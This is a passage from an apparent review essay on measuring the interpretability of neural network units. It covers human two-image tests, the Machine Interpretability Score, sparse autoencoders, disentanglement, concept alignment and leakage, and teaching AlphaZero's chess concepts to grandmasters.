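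Their survey, which covers research up to 2025, still describes the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved. It concludes that these models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because nothing in their training gives the prototypes a meaning that people understand. Different training runs can also produce different prototypes. Zhu, Fan and colleagues still described the prototypes in earlier models as tending to be repetitive when they introduced their own model in 2025, in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. Tests with doctors or other experts on their real tasks would be the most informative, but Elhadri and colleagues say researchers rarely run them because of the cost and effort.

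## Which measurable properties predict that people will understand a unit?

An image network can have tens of thousands of units, too many to test on people. If we could predict which units people will understand from an easy-to-compute measurement, researchers could inspect those units first, or train networks to have more of them. To find such a measurement, we need human interpretability scores for many units and a list of properties to compare them with.

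### Nine networks and 767 units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the two-image test on 767 units from nine image networks. They chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a random unit within it. About 30 people judged each unit. They collected 133,310 answers from more than 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 76,000, excluding the rest for reasons such as failed attention checks.

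The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million pictures from the web. Scale didn't help, although a larger network has more units and so might have been expected to give each one fewer meanings. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for every network, and most of the differences between networks weren't statistically significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

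Single units differed much more than networks did, even within one network, so there was plenty of variation for a good predictor to explain.

### Sparse and localised units were no easier

A channel's activations at all the positions in a picture form a map. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated three properties from these maps:

- the share of positions, averaged over many images, where the channel is inactive,
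- the share of images on which the channel is inactive everywhere, and
- the local contrast of the map, as a measure of whether activity is concentrated in one place.

Both inactivity measures are forms of lifetime sparseness, but they can disagree. Suppose each map has 49 positions. One channel is active at five positions on 10% of images, and another is active at one position on 50% of images. Both are inactive at 99% of positions, but the first is completely inactive on 90% of images and the second on only 50%.

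None of the three properties predicted the human scores. The sparseness measures were only weakly related to them. For local contrast, the rank correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across networks. With about 84 units per network, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, so this range is roughly what we should expect if contrast made no difference. The study could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

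The test may also have measured something besides understanding. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it on two of the networks, but replaced the nine strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which show almost nothing about what the unit responds to. People still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. They still saw the nine weakly activating images and could use them to eliminate an answer. If those images all show corn, a new picture of corn is probably the wrong choice. A unit's score therefore depends partly on what its weakest images look like, and there is no obvious reason for sparseness to predict that.

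### Does this count against training for sparsity?

The result is evidence against using sparseness to choose which units of an ordinary network to inspect. It is much weaker evidence on whether training for sparsity works, because a property can poorly predict which units in a network people will understand and still be a good training target.

A sparsity penalty can make a network's units easier to understand even when the sparseness of each unit doesn't predict whether people will understand it. Suppose a network has three units. One responds to sky, which appears in 20% of photographs. The other two each respond to both bagpipes and lobsters, which appear in 1% each and never together. These two mixed units are harder to understand than the sky unit, although they are sparser, each active on only 2% of photographs. A sparsity penalty would favour giving bagpipes one unit and lobsters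 the other, because that would lower L0, the average number of units active per photograph, from 0.24 to 0.22. People could then understand all three units, and the sky unit would be just as clear as the other two despite being active 20 times as often.

The 2023 study may also have included few units as sparse as those that sparsity training produces. Korznikov and colleagues limited a language model to eight active neurons out of 8,192, so its average neuron is active on at most 0.1% of tokens. If almost all the units in a sample are far more active than that, we can't learn much about such sparse neurons from their scores.

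### Less extreme images

The score of about 80% came from the easiest version of the test, in which one new photograph was among the most activating in all of ImageNet and the other was among the least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations, and matching ones from the low end. They kept the example images the same.

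Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. People did little better than chance when the examples were synthetic images. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than almost all of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, though about 13,000 activate it more strongly still. The drop in a unit's score was only weakly related to its score on the easy version, so a property that predicts scores on one version might not predict them on the other.

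Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder versions of the test are fair because the units' activations tail off smoothly. If a unit behaved differently on its strongest images, they would expect a separate peak there. The argument is weaker when a unit is very sparse. Suppose a unit detects lighthouses, and one photograph in a thousand contains a lighthouse. The photograph at the 99th percentile then doesn't contain one, so even someone who understood the unit perfectly would have to guess. A test like this favours units that respond to common things, so it would be a poor way to find out whether sparse units are easier to understand.

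### Localised activity in newer networks

Colin and colleagues found that localised activity is associated with understanding, but they compared whole networks instead of single units. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches. People saw the images that activated a latent most, with heat maps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph, and others described the latent in words. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

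They measured how localised a heat map is with the formula

H = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of pixels, L1 is the sum of their values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) gives H = 1 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives H = 0. So this is also a measure of sparsity, but across the positions in a picture instead of across units.

Networks with more localised latents did better on every measure. The rank correlation with localisation was 0.91 for clicking in the right place, 0.99 for how well descriptions matched the images, and 0.82 for how well people's descriptions agreed with each other. The scoring rule for clicks doesn't seem to explain the click result, because a random click scores lower on average for a localised latent than for a diffuse one.

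This doesn't contradict the 2023 result. Six averages can't show whether the more localised latents within a network are easier to understand, and networks differ in many other ways. People also saw the heat maps, and a single bright spot is a clearer hint than diffuse highlighting, so localised activity may make the explanation easier to read without making the concept simpler. Repeating the test without the heat maps would help check this.

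### The Machine Interpretability Score

The most successful predictor so far is how closely the images that activate a unit resemble one another. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), automated the two-image test by having a program compare the pictures. If a new activating photograph resembles the others that activate the unit, people can probably pick it out.

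Let q₊ be the new photograph that activates the unit strongly and q₋ the one that activates it weakly. Let E₊ and E₋ be the two sets of nine examples, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph and the examples in a set. The program calculates

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 pairs of new photographs.

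The constant α sets how large a difference in similarity must be for the program to give a confident answer. Zimmermann and colleagues give its value as 0.16, but similarities range from −1 to 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a score above 0.66. Some of their scores reach 0.99, so they presumably divide by 0.16 instead.

Suppose the strongly activating photograph has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the other photograph's averages are 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Then Δ₊ is 0.2, Δ₋ is −0.1 and the difference is 0.3. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 1.9, so p is 0.87.

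MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for the units from the 2023 study. The human scores are noisy because each unit has only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that this noise limits any predictor to a correlation of about 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

They also tested the score on units that nobody had judged yet. They picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The high-MIS units averaged 0.99, and the low-MIS units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The 236 people who took the test did best on the high-MIS units, worst on the low-MIS units, and in between on randomly chosen ones. Their average scores were close to the predictions, and the correlation across units was 0.85. This ordering is strong evidence that the score predicts how well people do,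 although choosing extreme units makes a high correlation easier to get.

This experiment shows that MIS can predict human scores. It doesn't show that making a unit's images more alike would make the unit easier to understand, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose units but didn't change any. They overstate the result when they call the experiment causal.

MIS also has the limits of the test it imitates. It uses the most extreme images, although the researchers have also calculated a version with less extreme ones. It would probably underrate a unit that responds to things that come in pairs, such as twins, shoes and cherries. People might recognise what these have in common even though the pictures look nothing alike.

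### Width, depth and accuracy in 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues could calculate MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 networks because it requires no human participants. They estimated that testing people on that many units would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. The best units scored about the same in every network. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units, some of which scored close to chance.

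More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Other differences between the networks, such as their design, may not fully explain this, because the same pattern appeared within a single network during training. In a ResNet-50, MIS rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, units may score highly partly because they detect simple features. Even before training, the network's units scored above chance, apparently because many of them responded to colour.

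Across six networks, Colin and colleagues found correlations of −0.48 and −0.60 between ImageNet accuracy and interpretability, much like the figure for 835 networks. They conclude that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated because they found no significant correlation, but with only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. They also found that people understood the latents of four newer, general-purpose networks less well than those of an older network of about the same size. On the clicking task, the older network scored 86 out of 100 and the newer ones scored between 71 and 80.

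Zimmermann and colleagues also report that units are more interpretable in deeper layers and in wider ones. If superposition is what makes units hard to understand, width should help. But the headline correlations are for averages over groups of layers, which hide most of the variation. The correlations for single layers are much weaker:

| Property | Type of layer | Grouped layers | Single layers |
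|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Depth | Batch normalisation | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Depth | Layer normalisation | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Depth | Group normalisation | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Width | Convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width | Batch normalisation | 0.41 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.26 means that width accounts for about 7% of the variation between layers. Width here is relative to other layers in the same network, and the researchers warn that it may be correlated with depth. As depth increases, scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, climb for most of the rest, and drop again near the end. In the human scores from 2023, depth had a clear effect only for the two networks trained with 400 million web images. These properties can describe broad trends, but they're poor predictors for any particular layer, let alone a particular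 unit.

### Sparse autoencoders under the same score

Zimmermann and colleagues also used MIS to compare one layer of GoogLeNet with standard and "gated" sparse autoencoders trained on it. They found no systematic difference in interpretability. The original layer scored 0.91 and the autoencoders scored about the same, but the test was exploratory and the layer's high score left little room for improvement.

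A less interpretable layer gave a different result. The original units of a ResNet-50 layer had an average MIS of 0.854, and standard autoencoders with up to ten times as many units reached 0.922. The researchers varied the strength of the sparsity penalty:

| L0 | MIS |
|---|---|
| 233 | 0.892 |
| 138 | 0.908 |
| 99 | 0.916 |
| 75 | 0.915 |
| 60 | 0.919 |
| 49 | 0.918 |
| 41 | 0.922 |
| 35 | 0.918 |

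Interpretability improved as L0 fell to about 100, then barely changed. The least sparse autoencoder scored 0.038 higher than the original layer, and the best one scored another 0.030 higher. We can't tell how much of the 0.038 gain came from sparsity and how much from having more units. These are also machine scores, based on images that produce extreme activations. As with absorption in language models, a latent could have consistent top images and still fail to respond to many other images that contain its concept.

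### Why clusters beat a sparse autoencoder

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a simpler index, the average similarity between the five images that most activate a direction. They compared several ways of finding directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. One method was K-means, which groups activations into clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a direction.

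The cluster centres had an average index of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The index has arbitrary units, and values closer to zero mean more similar images. Clustering, which has no sparsity penalty, scored better than the autoencoder, which in turn scored better than single neurons.

However, the index measures almost exactly what clustering optimizes. K-means groups inputs whose activations are close. If two activations are each within a distance of 1 from a cluster's centre, they are at most 2 apart. Activations with the same score along a direction can be much further apart. For example, (5, 8) and (5, −8) both score 5 along the first axis, but they are 16 apart. Klindt and colleagues measured image similarity with LPIPS, which compares pictures by their activations in another image network. Images that are close in one network are likely to be fairly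 close in another, so a cluster's top images should score well whether or not the cluster represents a single concept.

For example, a cluster of brown horses on green grass would have very similar top images. An autoencoder might have separate latents for "horse", "brown" and "grass". The top images for "brown" could include a horse, a violin and a loaf of bread, which would lower that latent's index even though it represents a simpler concept.

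The result isn't really evidence against sparsity either, because k-means assigns each input to exactly one cluster, so its code has an L0 of 1. Its success on this index may only show that examples of very specific combinations look alike.

Klindt and colleagues checked their similarity measure, LPIPS, against the 2023 human answers, but did not check the clusters themselves against them. LPIPS predicted people's choices moderately well in early layers and worse in later ones, so they used an early layer. Clusters had the largest advantage over neurons when the researchers judged similarity by colour alone, and clusters also scored higher than neurons in untrained networks. They also report that the top images for more interpretable directions lie closer together on a map of the images. But they drew that map from the same LPIPS distances as the interpretability index, so the two measures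 were bound to be related.

### Whose similarity is it?

The success of MIS seems to support the idea that similarity to examples makes concepts understandable, but MIS itself relies on human judgement. It measures similarity with DreamSim, which was built from several image networks and then trained further on people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Zimmermann and colleagues also set α using human scores for 5% of the units. So although MIS needs no new human answers, it isn't an intrinsic property of the units.

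The correlation with human scores for single units depends heavily on the similarity measure. It is 0.80 with DreamSim, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.50 with LPIPS, though all three rank whole networks about equally well. DreamSim's training on human judgements may not explain its higher correlation, because it also uses more modern networks with more training data. A fairer comparison would use DreamSim's own networks before that training, but Zimmermann and colleagues don't report one.

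Colin and colleagues found a related pattern across their six networks. People understood a network's latents better if its broad groupings matched people's own, for example on whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations with people's performance were about 0.85 using one set of human judgements. Using another set, they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and weren't significant. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, didn't predict better understanding. Again, the match on broad categories can't be calculated without first collecting human judgements.

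Using MIS as a training target would be riskier than using it to predict scores. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that designers might produce networks that score very well but remain hard for people to understand. The correlation of 0.80 comes from networks that were not trained to score well. A network trained to do so could learn units whose top images are similar by DreamSim's measure but whose other activations make no sense, and the standard version of the score would not detect this.

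### Is there anything similar for text?

The nearest equivalent for language models is the text-similarity score that Paulo and Belrose compared with human answers. The correlation was only 0.48 until they gave the similarity model extra training. General similarity may be a worse guide for text than for images, since a single comma can activate a latent in two passages that have nothing else in common.

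A simpler candidate is how often a latent is active. Researchers have repeatedly found "dense" latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and in some cases more than 50%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these reflect real computations in the model rather than by-products of training. Some track a token's position in the text, and others relate to entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Frequent activity therefore doesn't mean that a latent is meaningless.

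People might find a latent hard to understand from examples even if it is easy to describe. For instance, a latent might be active on the first 50 tokens of every document. Someone shown short excerpts with the active words marked would see "the", "Thursday" and "of", but not where each excerpt came from in the document. The latent would get a low score because of how the test displays it. A latent for one rare word would score well, but autoencoders find latents like that even in untrained networks. A link between rare activity and high scores could therefore come mostly from latents that detect single words.

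Very active latents are also hard to test with standard methods. An intrusion test needs a passage that doesn't activate the latent at all. If a latent is active on half of all tokens, independently for each token, only about one in a thousand ten-token passages would qualify. For images, Colin and colleagues removed latents active on more than 10% of patches before they tested anyone, so their results can't show whether people find those latents harder to understand.

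## Can any property of the representation alone guarantee interpretability?

The Machine Interpretability Score predicts human scores well, but it relies on human judgements of which pictures look alike. Sparsity and closeness to training examples involve no human judgement, and Marconato and colleagues object that they leave out the person who has to understand the concept. For example, a network that reads tissue slides might have a unit for "intraepithelial", which means inside the layer of cells that lines an organ. A pathologist would understand this unit and her patient wouldn't, but the unit is equally sparse for both.

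### What the argument rules out

The argument rules out a universal standard for interpretability. Any threshold on a score classifies "intraepithelial" as either interpretable or not, but the pathologist understands the word and the patient doesn't, so the classification is wrong for one of them.

A guarantee is harder to rule out, because a very strict property might admit only concepts that everyone understands. But sparsity and closeness to training examples can't provide one. If the network also had a unit for purple spots, and these appeared on exactly as many slides as "intraepithelial", the two units would be equally sparse, and each could have a prototype identical to a stored patch. Any threshold that admitted the purple spots would therefore also admit "intraepithelial", which the patient doesn't understand.

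Some other property could guarantee interpretability. For example, a program could check whether a unit's activation always equals a picture's average brightness, and nearly everyone would understand the units that passed. But the programmer would have to know that people understand brightness, so choosing the property would still require human judgement.

The argument also allows for a property of the representation to correlate usefully with interpretability. Suppose that out of 100 concepts, the pathologist and the patient both understand 60, neither understands 25, and only the pathologist understands the other 15. A score that perfectly identified the 75 concepts the pathologist understands would still be correct for the patient on 85 of the 100. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on how much people's concepts differ, which is probably less for holiday photographs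 than for tissue slides.

### The name transfer game

Marconato and colleagues include the person in the definition by describing two observers of the same input. The network turns a picture into activations, and a person turns the picture into her own named concepts. Her concepts needn't be the true causes of what she sees. Most people can tell that an apple is red without knowing the biology that made it ripen, and a colour-blind person misses real differences in colour.

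A person can understand a network's units if she can name them after her own concepts without changing what the names mean. Marconato and colleagues compare this to having a set of knobs, one for each of her concepts, and a display of the network's units. If she turns the colour knob and only one unit changes, she can call that unit "colour".

A representation has concept alignment with her if it meets two conditions:

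- Each unit depends on only one of her concepts, so changing anything else leaves the unit as it was.
- When she turns that concept's knob steadily one way, the unit's average activation also moves steadily one way.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which means that each unit encodes only one cause. Disentanglement still allows several units to encode the same cause, such as one unit for temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Alignment is stricter than disentanglement because it also requires the second condition.

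A small example shows why the second condition matters. Each picture contains one object, which has one of six shades from yellow to red and one of six shapes from narrow to wide. All 36 combinations are equally common. One unit represents the shape, and another represents the colour in one of two ways:

| Shade | 0 (yellow) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned colour unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
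| Scrambled colour unit | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Both codes are disentangled, because changing the shape never affects the colour unit. But someone who changed the colour one shade at a time would see the scrambled unit jump from 3 to 0 to 5. If she looked at its top-activating examples, she would see only objects of shade 2 and might call the unit "orange", which doesn't explain why it is also fairly active on shade 4. She could memorise the unit's values for six shades, but not for a thousand. All 720 ways to assign these six numbers to the six shades are disentangled, but only two are aligned, one rising and one falling.

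Sparsity can't distinguish the two codes, because both colour units take the same six values equally often and so have the same L0 and L1. A property that also used the pixels might distinguish them, for example by checking whether similar pictures get similar activations. But it would need a measure of similarity between pictures, and a computed measure can differ from people's judgments, as it did in ProtoPNet.

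Some concepts need more than one number. A network might store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of how far across and how far up it is. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend alignment to groups of units. Each group must match one group of the person's concepts, and the person must be able to anticipate how the units will change. They acknowledge that testing this second condition requires user studies, so this version of alignment can't be checked by mathematics alone.

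Alignment also makes units much easier to name. If a person has 20 yes/no concepts and the network's units are aligned with them, she can find the matches by changing each unit once. If the network mixes the same information across units, Marconato and colleagues estimate that it could take up to 2²⁰ examples, or about a million.

Alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person can misread an aligned explanation because she is distracted or has too much to read. Perfect alignment isn't necessary either. People communicate well enough with slightly different meanings, and a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs an aligned "red" but not an aligned "blue". The theory of alignment consists of definitions and proofs, so it doesn't show how much better people would do with aligned units on tests like those in the earlier experiments.

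### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

No method can guarantee even disentanglement from unlabelled data without further assumptions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that when several independent causes produce the data, infinitely many other sets of variables could have produced exactly the same data, with every new variable depending on every original cause. It is therefore impossible to identify the true set from the data alone.

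If two causes each follow the same bell curve, we can construct such variables by rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The rotated variables are also independent and follow the same bell curve. For other distributions, we can convert each cause to a bell curve by matching ranks, rotate, and convert back. The new variables have the same distribution as the originals, so they are equally sparse.

This may seem to contradict the earlier example, in which a sparsity penalty favoured separate axes for French text and legal language. The difference is that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding up fixed directions. Converting to a bell curve and back bends the axes, and sums of fixed directions can't rebuild the activations from bent axes. Sparsity can therefore identify the right axes only because we have already assumed that concepts are directions. (The theorem also assumes that causes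 vary continuously, so it doesn't cover causes that are exactly zero on most inputs.)

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images, such as small shapes on a plain background. They used six methods, six penalty strengths per method, and 50 random starts for each combination. Because they knew the true causes of the differences between images, they could score how disentangled each model was. The method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start.

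Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relationship with disentanglement, so they couldn't distinguish the good models from the bad ones. When a new model reused the settings that had scored best on one collection, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 81% of the time on that collection, but only 59% of the time on a randomly chosen different one.

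The theorem leaves open the possibility that real data have some structure that favours the true causes, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. Some assumptions do seem to work better than others. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, matched learned concepts with human labels that the models hadn't seen in training. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

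| Model | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network (sparsity) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| LCBM (their own model) | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

LCBM treats each concept as present or absent and controls how often it is present across a batch of pictures. It also gives each concept a longer vector to carry details. The models differ in too many ways for us to attribute the results to any one property, and ProtoPNet is at a disadvantage because each of its prototypes belongs to a single class. De Santis and colleagues also tested 72 people, who found intruder images more easily among LCBM's concepts than among BotCL's. This test didn't include the other two models in the table.

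### What leaks through concept labels

Even a unit trained on people's labels for one concept can carry information about something else, which researchers call concept leakage.

Marconato and colleagues discuss a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "has a tail" and "has fur". Since nearly all cats and dogs have both, it should do little better than guess. But suppose it outputs a probability of 0.97 for fur on cats and 0.93 on dogs. The rest of the model can then separate the animals by checking whether "fur" is above 0.95. Every concept prediction is correct, but a person who reads "fur: 0.97" won't realise that the number also means "cat".

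*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to such "soft" values. A "hard" model rounds them to yes or no, which removes the difference between 0.97 and 0.93. Marconato and colleagues think the underlying problem is a lack of alignment. In their example, a model learns shape and size from labelled pictures in which the object is always in the centre. When the object appears near a corner instead, the shape and size units contain information about its position.

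*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the true concepts allow. If the best possible predictor using the true concepts would be right 70% of the time and the model is right 85%, the leakage is 15 percentage points. Leakage is a problem for anyone who corrects the model's concepts by hand. Changing "fur" from 0.93 to 1 is a correct edit, but it removes the signal for "dog" hidden in the exact value and can make the answer wrong.

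Leakage can be extreme. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a frog might get a truck's labels, and then retrain the model. A model that depends on its concepts should then do no better than chance, and a hard model did fall to about that level. But another model, LF-CBM, was almost as accurate as with the true labels, so its accuracy evidently didn't depend on whether its concepts meant what their names suggested.

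Marconato and colleagues prove that an aligned representation can't leak in this way, because each unit depends on only one concept. Their earlier model, GlanceNets, uses some concept labels to encourage alignment and makes no prediction when an input contains something unfamiliar. But it is designed to align its representation with the causes of the data, which may not be the concepts of the person reading the explanation.

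### Using labels to check a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also use labels to check concepts that a network has learned without them. This could help with sparse autoencoders, because different training runs often produce different latents. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) tests whether an autoencoder can reproduce the directions that a concept bottleneck model has learned from labels. The autoencoder passes if a weighted sum of a few of its latents, with no negative weights, approximates the labelled direction.

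For example, if the latents are (1, 0) and (1, 1), they can reproduce a labelled direction (3, 1) as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). They can't reproduce (1, 3), which would need a negative weight, −2, on the first latent. An autoencoder with thousands of latents might reproduce almost any direction by combining enough of them, so it matters how few it needs. Rocchi and colleagues also compare the activations themselves and show that none of their measures is sufficient alone.

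Rocchi and colleagues found a "sweet spot" of sparsity at which autoencoders best matched the labelled concepts. This suggests that sparsity helps only up to a point, although they measured how well the latents matched the labels, not how well people understood the latents. They acknowledge that the labels are incomplete and reflect people's biases. A labelled direction may also contain leaked information, so an autoencoder that separated the concepts properly could score worse.

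### Fitting concepts to people's judgements

Researchers can infer concepts from people's judgements of similarity instead of choosing them in advance. In a method that Hebart and colleagues published in 2020, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. A program then gives each picture a list of non-negative numbers that predicts these choices. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, the similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their lists, and the program converts the three similarities in each trial into probabilities.

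Suppose the two dimensions turn out to mean "animal" and "metallic", and the lists are (2, 0) for a dog, (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a spoon. The similarity is 2 for the dog and cat, and 0 for the other two pairs. The predicted probability that people will pick the spoon as the odd one out is e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%.

Training minimises the error in these predictions plus an L1 penalty on the numbers. As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty is needed to determine the axes, because rotating the dimensions leaves every similarity unchanged.

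Collecting the judgements takes a lot of work. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* uses the same task and lists 14,190 possible triplets for only 45 objects. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* reports 1,252,704 choices from 6,036 people for 768 videos of human actions. Those videos form about 75 million possible triplets, so there is about one choice for every 60 triplets.

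The method can capture many distinctions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions found from 600 pictures of materials. But these dimensions describe the people who made the judgements, not what a network computes, so researchers still have to find matching units in the network or train the network to have them. The judgements also come from many people, and the dimensions may not suit a pathologist any better than sparsity does.

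### Teaching people new concepts

Requiring learned concepts to match those a person already has may be too strict, because people can learn new ones, as Olah and colleagues did when they found high-low frequency detectors. Research on chess has tested this more systematically. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had come to represent many human chess concepts without training on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players didn't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

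Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activation space for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step of a plan, where z⁺ is the activations along the moves that AlphaZero chose and z⁻ is the activations along a worse alternative. Among the directions that satisfied this, they took the one with the smallest L1 norm. This limits how many neurons a direction uses, not how often it is active, so it isn't activation sparsity.

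They then checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's own games.

Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move:

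| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because with eight rises and two falls it can't be less than about 0.32. Even so, chance alone would rarely produce a gain this large.

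It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They also find it hard to put the concepts into words. One involves provoking a small weakness in the opponent's pawns so that a later queen sacrifice will work, but they admit that it isn't obvious what this has in common with the concept's other examples. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to apply concepts that nobody can yet describe, in which case they would do well on a test of prediction even though they couldn't name the concepts.

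Marconato and colleagues' theory can accommodate this if a person's vocabulary can grow, so that a concept becomes aligned with her once she has learned it. Interpretability would then depend on what she can learn and how much time she has. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected that only players at that level could learn these concepts, so interpretability would still differ between audiences.

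Schut and colleagues' check on an earlier version of AlphaZero measures a property that a computer can calculate without asking anyone. All 13 concepts they taught the grandmasters had passed it, but the grandmasters improved on only eight, so passing doesn't guarantee that people will learn a concept. The check may still be a useful filter, but finding out would have required teaching the grandmasters some concepts that failed it.
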